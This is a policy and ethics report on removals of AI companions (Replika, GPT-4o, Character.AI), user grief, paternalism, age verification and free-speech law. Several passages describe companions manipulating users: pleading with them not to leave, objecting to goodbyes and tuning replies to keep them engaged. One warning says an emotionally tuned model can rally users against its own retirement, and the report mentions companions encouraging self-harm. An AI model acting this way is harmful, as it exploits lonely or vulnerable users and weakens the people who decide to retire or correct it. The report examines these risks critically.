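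The reason for the removal is disputed. On 3 February the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to this order. Kuyda, Replika's founder, told Reuters that the order was unrelated and that she wanted to set safety standards.

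The Garante later fined Luka €5 million. According to Garante's *AI* (2025), the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data by February 2023, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no age checks although it claimed to exclude minors. Luka was appealing when the Garante announced the fine in May 2025. None of these grounds required Luka to remove erotic role-play for adults, so if the order prompted the removal, the company went much further than it had to.

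Users mourned, asked for refunds and demanded an explanation. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, Luka let everyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

### Mourning a companion that is still there

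Butterworth could still talk to Lily Rose, but he felt that he had lost her. De Freitas and colleagues explain this with earlier research, which found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by personality and moral character than by memory. A companion that remembers everything but has turned cold can therefore seem like somebody else.

The team collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika communities on Reddit from January and February 2023. After the change, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about a quarter to well over a third. The negative share did not rise in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update. Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the change to 63 (0.65%) after it.

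These figures show that the change upset people, but they are a poor measure of how many. Upset users have more reason to post, so different people may have been writing in February than in January. The software also made mistakes. When the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing a Replika.

The team then ran two experiments in which 622 users of various AI companions imagined an update to their own. They rated how much they would mourn the original:

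| Imagined update | Expected mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | 8 |
| The companion becomes cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| The same, but the user can go back to the old version | 39 |
| Second experiment: no change | 14 |
| The companion understands language better | 21 |
| It can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | 40 |

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts, but they were predicting their feelings about an update that hadn't happened. The option to go back reduced the mourning they expected, though it remained far higher than with no change.

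Two smaller surveys suggest how strong the bond can be. In one, 101 Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In the other, 120 users expected to mourn their Replika less than a pet but more than a favourite car or app. The researchers recruited both groups in Replika's online communities, the second with help from the company's chief executive, so the samples probably included few casual users.

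### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI presented the change as technical progress, but some users grieved for the old model. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

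After GPT-4o returned, OpenAI confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

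The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The total also appears to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o after August.

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described practical dependence on it, such as a business built around its style. About 6% did both. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, these were the most common:

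- trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship (37%)
- its style and the quality of its replies (31%)
- users' rights, such as the right to choose (29%)
- the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%)

A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts in Wu's study. A human researcher has so far checked only its coding of reasons, for 200 posts. Their agreement was moderate to good, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

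Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users grieved. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to use a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return. But some grieving users never post. Butterworth found the isolation the worst part, because he didn't know how to tell anyone around him that he was mourning a chatbot.

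### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. The change took effect on 25 November. Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower gradually, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. The company replaced chat with tools for making videos and stories with the characters.

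Child safety advocates praised the decision. But KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported a Berkeley bioethics professor's warning that teenagers who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. This was a prediction, and how the teenagers fared is much less well documented than how Replika and GPT-4o users reacted.

It is also uncertain how many minors the ban reached, because it depended on the company knowing their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes early questions about the planned age checks. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company €158,000 for data protection violations and found problems with its age checks and safeguards for minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

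### What grief is evidence of

One reading of these events is that the companions mattered to people and that taking them away did harm, since most people who grieve have lost something good. Many GPT-4o users also objected for reasons that had little to do with attachment, such as the replacement being worse at the work they used it for.

Users' grief can also be read as a sign of the dependence that limits are meant to prevent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the #keep4o protest as a grief reaction driven by attachment. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Replika users showed signs of dependence well before 2023. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which users felt that Replika had needs they had to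 look after.

Users' grief doesn't show which of these readings is right, because both predict it. People mourn good marriages, and some also miss partners who treated them badly. The second reading also becomes impossible to refute if every protest counts as a symptom of dependence, because then no protest could show that a limit was a mistake.

Evidence from some months later would be more useful, especially if researchers compared people who lost a companion with similar people who kept theirs:

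| Six months after the loss, compared with similar users | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Lonelier or more depressed | The limit did lasting harm |
| Less lonely and seeing more people | The companion had displaced human contact |
| About the same | The grief passed, and the limit brought no lasting benefit |
| Attached to a similar companion elsewhere | The limit mostly changed the provider |

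The Reddit data on Replika end less than four weeks after the change, which is too soon to distinguish between these outcomes. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI services for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and had agreed to stop.

Character.AI's ban allows a better comparison, between users who turned 18 shortly before 25 November 2025 and could keep chatting, and users a few months younger who could not. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference in loneliness or sleep would probably come from losing access. Researchers would have to allow for teenagers who lied about their age and those who went back to the app when they turned 18.

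### Making the loss smaller

Replika's users got no notice, minors on Character.AI got 27 days, and GPT-4o's users got 15 days before its final retirement. Notice lets people say goodbye, save conversations and find other support. It doesn't prevent distress, and #keep4o posts peaked around the announced retirement date. Notice also keeps the feature available for longer, which is acceptable when a companion is merely too affectionate but not when it encourages self-harm.

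A gradual change may be gentler if the company reduces the time users can spend with a companion, as Character.AI did. Gradually reducing the companion's warmth could be worse. Butterworth sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again, and Tong describes those weeks as an emotional rollercoaster for him. If identity matters as much as De Freitas and colleagues think, a character that stays the same but is available for fewer hours should be easier to part with than one whose personality slowly changes, though nobody has yet tested this.

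Exempting existing adult users avoids the loss. Luka did this when it restored the old Replika for people who had joined before February 2023. But the exemption covers the most attached users, who may be the people a limit was meant to help, and the company has to keep an old version running. Exempting existing child users makes little sense, because a 13-year-old who already has a companion is no less vulnerable than one who doesn't. New York's law lets both new and existing adult users access the restricted features if they pass an age check.

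Exporting chat histories costs a company little, and China's measures already give users the right to copy theirs. A transcript preserves what the companion said, but another model given the transcript may respond quite differently. GPT-4o's users had this problem. Wu notes that developers can still use a version from November 2024, but OpenAI has not released a fixed copy of the later version that ran in ChatGPT.

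Users seem to want an explanation more than money. In 46% of the #keep4o posts with a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions. In 12% they wanted a fairer transition, and in 1% they wanted compensation or another specific remedy. Nobody has yet checked this part of Wu's coding.

These measures work only if the company can still carry them out, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that even a popular company may not be able to. De Freitas and colleagues suggest requiring app makers to explain how they will prevent harm from the attachments their products create. This requirement could include a plan for closure. A provider would have to keep a working export tool, prepare a notice that refers distressed users to human help, and set aside enough money to run the service for a final month. The reserve would burden small companies, but they are also the most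 likely to close suddenly.

### Where users go afterwards

Some users try to keep their companion. Lai describes Jaime Banks's study of the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while others mourned it as dead. Replika's users looked for ways around the new filter. When ByteDance removed custom characters from Doubao in China, the company itself directed users to its companion app.

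These examples show that people move, but not how many do or whether they end up with weaker protection. Only 2% of the #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives, which could mean that few people left or that those who did stopped posting. A minor may not need to leave if claiming to be an adult is enough to keep the same characters.

Researchers could use New York's law to measure this by recording which apps teenagers use before and after 1 January 2027, both in New York and in a state without such a law. If use of obscure companion apps rose only in New York, the law would be the likely cause. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's limits nationwide.

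## Whether the state should limit what users choose

An adult who loses an AI companion because of a new law can fairly ask what justifies the law. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may restrict adults against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Companions may harm others a little, for instance a spouse who gets less attention, but so do ordinary hobbies such as golf. Nearly all the arguments for limiting adults are therefore paternalistic, because they concern the user's own good.

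Mill allowed an exception. If a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this soft paternalism, which overrides a choice only when the person is misinformed, coerced or unable to decide. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and free choice. Much of the dispute about companions is over whether limiting users' choices would be soft or hard paternalism.

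### The case for limits

Supporters of limits can argue as follows:

1. Some human-like features foreseeably make some users dependent.
2. Those users cannot easily foresee the dependence or resist it.
3. Providers profit from it.
4. Milder measures do not prevent it.
5. The state may therefore limit the features.

The claim about cause has the weakest evidence. The British trial did not test the warm features separately. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a report to the US Congress, found that much of the evidence on companions comes from short-term research or company disclosures, according to Legis1's summary. The report suggests that Congress could fund longer studies. Supporters can reply that the evidence required should depend on how much users would lose from the limit. Modest evidence would justify removing a companion's pleas not to leave, which are worth almost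 nothing to most users, but limiting memory requires better evidence because users value it highly.

People also fail to foresee how attached they will become to other people, yet states do not restrict dating for that reason. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) favours regulation but rejects the stereotype of users as socially deficient. The research it reviews suggests that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense bond, and that users actively negotiate the bond's boundaries. But the same research also suggests that people often start with practical tasks and become attached gradually, so they may never have decided to begin a relationship. The paper treats vulnerability as dependent on a person's circumstances. For example, someone who was able to choose an app may be much less able to leave it after a bereavement.

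Profit weakens the assumption that a company will fix a harmful product without being told to. It doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong, since a café also profits from its regulars. Unlike a café owner, though, a companion company controls one side of the relationship.

Notices do little for people who already know they are talking to software, but legislators have hardly tried anything between a notice and a ban. ITIF recommends customization and parental controls. Fraser and colleagues think that OpenAI's own safeguards address unhealthy relationships better than the laws they examined in Australia, New York and California, but nobody can enforce those safeguards. That is a good argument for making such measures compulsory, but a weaker one for banning features for adults, because milder requirements are still largely untested.

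The argument also needs a premise that supporters often leave out, that a limit costs other users less than it saves the dependent ones.

### The case against limits

Opponents can make their own argument:

1. Adults may choose their relationships, including ones that others find foolish.
2. Many users get comfort from a companion.
3. The state judges intimacy badly.
4. Limits fall hardest on isolated people, who have the fewest alternatives.
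5. The state should therefore leave adults' companions alone.

A law restricting a company's AI companions would also restrict their users, just as a ban on selling novels restricts readers. Defenders of regulation therefore can't answer the claim about choice by saying that the law limits only a product, not anyone's affections. A better reply is that a free choice has to include the choice to leave. Mill himself thought that freedom does not include selling oneself into slavery. Requiring a companion to accept a goodbye protects the user's autonomy, but forbidding it to say "I love you" to an adult who wants to hear it overrides that autonomy.

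The trials found little lasting effect on average well-being, but comfort on a bad night matters even if it doesn't last, just as a film can be worth watching without leaving its audience happier a month later. That comfort is a reason to oppose a particular limit only if it depends on the feature the limit removes. Users may get much of the same comfort from a companion that listens well and never claims to be in love.

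States have a poor record of regulating intimacy. Some American states banned interracial marriage until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1967, and some still criminalized gay sex in 2003. Officials who find love for a machine distasteful could repeat the mistake. But those laws condemned people for whom they loved, whereas a rule about how AI companions handle farewells concerns how a seller treats a customer, and states have more experience judging that. States can also err by regulating too little. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

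A housebound widow loses more when her AI companion changes than someone with a busy social life does. If companions make some people dependent, she may also be at greater risk from an unrestricted one, and the trials have not settled whether the loss or the risk is greater. Either way, a state that takes away her companion ought to offer her another source of company.

### Gambling, alcohol, novels and therapy

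AI companions resemble gambling in that a small share of customers may suffer most of the harm while the company profits from them. Britain lets adults gamble but restricts the product. Since 2025 it has capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24, and people can exclude themselves from all licensed gambling sites at once. The comparison is unfair to companions in one respect, because the odds guarantee that slot players lose money on average, while a typical companion user may lose nothing. Users can also grieve for a companion they lose, which doesn't happen with slot machines.

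Most countries tax alcohol and forbid its sale to children but let adults drink. American Prohibition showed that a ban can push customers towards worse suppliers. Drunk drivers kill other people, which gives the state a reason to act that even Mill would accept. That reason is much weaker for AI companions.

Romance novels are the best comparison for opponents of limits to make. They offer lovers with few human faults, and regulators aren't concerned that some readers finish several a week. But an AI companion, unlike a novel, can learn which sentences bring a particular user back and can object when she tries to leave.

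Therapists also form close relationships for money, and their professional codes forbid sex with a client even if the client consents, because the client's trust makes consent unreliable. This shows that firm limits on intimacy can coexist with warmth. However, clients see a therapist to get better, and they eventually stop going, while many companion users want company. Applying therapists' rules to companions would forbid the romance that some adults want from them.

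### Why the case is stronger for children

Mill's principle applied only to adults. Most societies already keep children away from alcohol and gambling, and parents make many choices for them. Fraser and colleagues call young people the clearest case for protection, because they are still learning how to form relationships and are more susceptible to persuasive technology. Limiting a 10-year-old's use of an AI companion is at most soft paternalism, since few people think a 10-year-old can weigh the risk of dependence. However, the main trials of companions studied adults, so the argument for protecting children rests more on general knowledge about childhood than on evidence about companions.

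There are still arguments against strict limits. Baker Botts notes that when Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill in 2025, he wrote that it is imperative for adolescents to learn to interact safely with AI. ITIF adds that companions can give young people a safe place to explore sides of themselves that they wouldn't express elsewhere. Both arguments are stronger for a 17-year-old than for a 9-year-old, but a law with a single cut-off at 18 treats them alike and then removes all protection when they reach that age. A law can instead relax its limits in stages, as Britain does with its lower gambling stake limit for young adults.

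### Proving one's age to receive ordinary warmth

A rule for children affects adults too, because the company has to find out who is a child. Popular AI points out that New York's age check extends the law well beyond children.

Age checks also make mistakes. Suppose software estimates age from a photograph, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years (an invented figure). The company can admit anyone whose estimated age is at least 18, or it can be more cautious and require an estimate of at least 25.

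| | Estimate of 18 required | Estimate of 25 required |
|---|---|---|
| A 17-year-old passes | 37% | 0.4% |
| A 22-year-old fails | 9% | 84% |
| A 30-year-old fails | Almost never | 5% |

The stricter check keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but most 22-year-olds have to prove their age in another way, such as with an identity document. Young adults are among the people most likely to use AI for company, so the check burdens many of the adults who want these features.

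Unlike an age check in a shop, an online check can leave a lasting record that links a user's name to a companion. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports a similar objection from NetChoice, a technology trade association, which argues that age assurance pushes websites to collect sensitive information from everyone. A breach can then expose that information. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photographs, which had been used to review age appeals.

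Better age-check systems keep users' identities separate from their app use. One organisation checks the user's age and issues a digital token that confirms only that the user is over 18. The companion app accepts the token without receiving the user's name and, if the system is well designed, the issuer doesn't learn which app the user opened. Teenagers can still borrow a parent's phone, and people without documents may be unable to get a token. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else can know, such as a gay man living with hostile relatives, may distrust even this system and go without the chatbot.

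How much of this burden is reasonable depends on which features require adults to prove their age. Checking age for sexual role-play is much like checking it for pornography. Requiring a check before a chatbot can ask how yesterday's interview went is harder to justify. Restricting fewer features would mean that fewer adults have to prove their age.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment could block a limit on users' choices even if the ethical case for it is good. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains the tests that courts apply. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state must usually show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test, called strict scrutiny. A law that burdens speech regardless of content faces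 intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, Character Technologies compared its app with older media. According to Courthouse News, it cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". Legal Newsline reports that Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". Briefly's *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?* quotes her reasoning that the decision depended on how the app resembled protected media, not on whether it did. She found that the company had not developed the comparison.

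However, Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have*. A free speech group supported the company's request for permission to appeal immediately (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*), but the case settled before any appeals court ruled.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling a mistake. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if output is not speech, the government could dictate what chatbots say. This is a serious concern, since a government could then order chatbots to praise it. By contrast, Thayer's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection because they respond to individual users instead of providing a public square. But private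 conversations are speech too, so this argument is weak by itself.

It is harder to say whose speech a companion's output is. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that AI might weaken the link between a platform's decisions and the human choices that the Constitution protects. In August 2026 a federal trial court found that platforms had not shown that feeds which merely predict what will engage each user are protected expression. Language models also work by prediction, but a developer who trains one to be affectionate has chosen its manner. The more deliberately a company designs a companion's affection, the stronger its claim to be speaking through the companion, but the easier it is for a plaintiff to argue that the company intended the effects.

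### Rules about content and rules about design

If a companion's output is speech, a rule's legality depends largely on whether it applies to what the companion says or to how the product works. Courts have begun to make this distinction for social media, mostly in preliminary rulings. They have not applied it to companions, so the last column of the table is a guess.

| Social media rule | Ruling | Similar rule for companions |
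|---|---|---|
| Hide "like" counts from minors by default | Targets content, probably unconstitutional | No "I missed you" |
| Make minors' accounts private by default | Neutral as to content, probably constitutional | No contact with other users by default |
| No endless scrolling | Burdens speech little, probably constitutional | A pause after two hours |
| Liability for the timing of notifications | Restricts protected speech | No unprompted messages at night |

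Most of New York's feature bans depend on what the chatbot says, so they would probably face strict scrutiny. Its memory rule looks more like a design rule, but it could also be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because the Supreme Court has held that limits on how someone uses information they already have can restrict speech.

New York would also have to defend its age check. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for certain pornographic websites, partly because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them. That reasoning does not extend easily to New York's law, which covers speech that is not obscene, such as compliments. Trial courts have mostly ruled against laws that restrict minors' access to social media, though two federal appeals courts have recently sided with Florida and Ohio.

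No one appears to have challenged a companion law on these grounds by early December 2026, but lawsuits over related laws are increasing. In November NetChoice sued New York over warning labels for social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the labels as forcing websites to speak for the state. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports NetChoice's suit against New York's SAFE for Kids Act, another social media law. NetChoice has also welcomed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's general AI law. New York's second companion law takes effect in January, so a challenge may follow.

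### A thousand users

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of policy depends on the facts. Suppose that 1,000 adults use a companion with very affectionate features. The features add 1 point of well-being each for 960 of these users. The other 40 become dependent and lose 20 points each. With no limit, the total is

960 × 1 − 40 × 20 = 160

A general ban removes the features for everyone, so the total is 0. Under a default limit, the features start switched off, but adults can turn them on in the settings. If 70% of the contented users and half of the vulnerable ones do so, the total is 672 − 400 = 272. Under a triggered limit, the company removes the features only for people who show signs of dependence. If its software detects 24 of the 40 vulnerable users in time to prevent the harm, and wrongly restricts 48 contented users, the total is 912 − 320 = 592.

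Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | No limit | Ban | Default limit | Triggered limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 160 | 0 | 272 | **592** |
| Dependence costs 40 points | −640 | 0 | −128 | **272** |
| The features add only 0.2 points | −608 | **0** | −266 | −138 |
| 90% of vulnerable users lift the default limit | 160 | 0 | −48 | **592** |
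| The software finds only 10% of vulnerable users | 160 | 0 | **272** | 192 |
| After a ban, 75% of vulnerable users and 25% of the others find an unrestricted app | 160 | −360 | 272 | **592** |

The ban is the best option only when the features add little, for instance because a less affectionate companion would comfort people nearly as well. Warmth had almost no effect on average in the British trial, which is consistent with this, but the trial didn't study people who had sought out an affectionate companion.

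The triggered limit does well mainly because the example assumes good detection software. Researchers have not yet shown that software can detect the most worrying signs of dependence. The company would also have to monitor all 1,000 users, and if each user minded the monitoring by more than 0.32 points, the default limit would do better. Even accurate software could trigger a harmful response. According to FIRE, a New York bill, S 5668, would shut certain companions down for 24 hours after a user expresses possible thoughts of self-harm. This could leave the user alone during a crisis.

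How well the default limit works depends on which users lift it. Since 2010, American banks have needed customers' consent to charge overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off card payments. The legal scholar Lauren Willis found that banks pressed customers hard for this consent, and that those who overdrew most often were especially likely to give it. The users most attached to their companions might likewise be especially likely to lift the limit, particularly if the companion asked them to.

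A law could make this less likely by banning the companion from mentioning the setting and by making users wait a day before a looser limit takes effect, while tighter limits would apply at once. British gambling sites must already handle deposit limits this way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar choice for ChatGPT, which would "act like a friend" only if the user wanted it to. But without a law, a company can change its default when fewer users return.

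Adding up points also assumes that small pleasures for many people can outweigh serious harm to a few. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. He argued that the station should cut off a World Cup match to free him, however many people are watching. Unlike the technician, the 40 dependent users chose the app. The comparison is stronger for someone who came for help with a spreadsheet and became attached to features that were on by default.

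A federal court in Arkansas gave more weight to the majority. Some users become addicted to "likes" and comments, but the court objected to banning these features for that reason when many others use them to communicate without becoming addicted. A default limit partly addresses both concerns, since the majority can still have the features and nobody gets them without asking.
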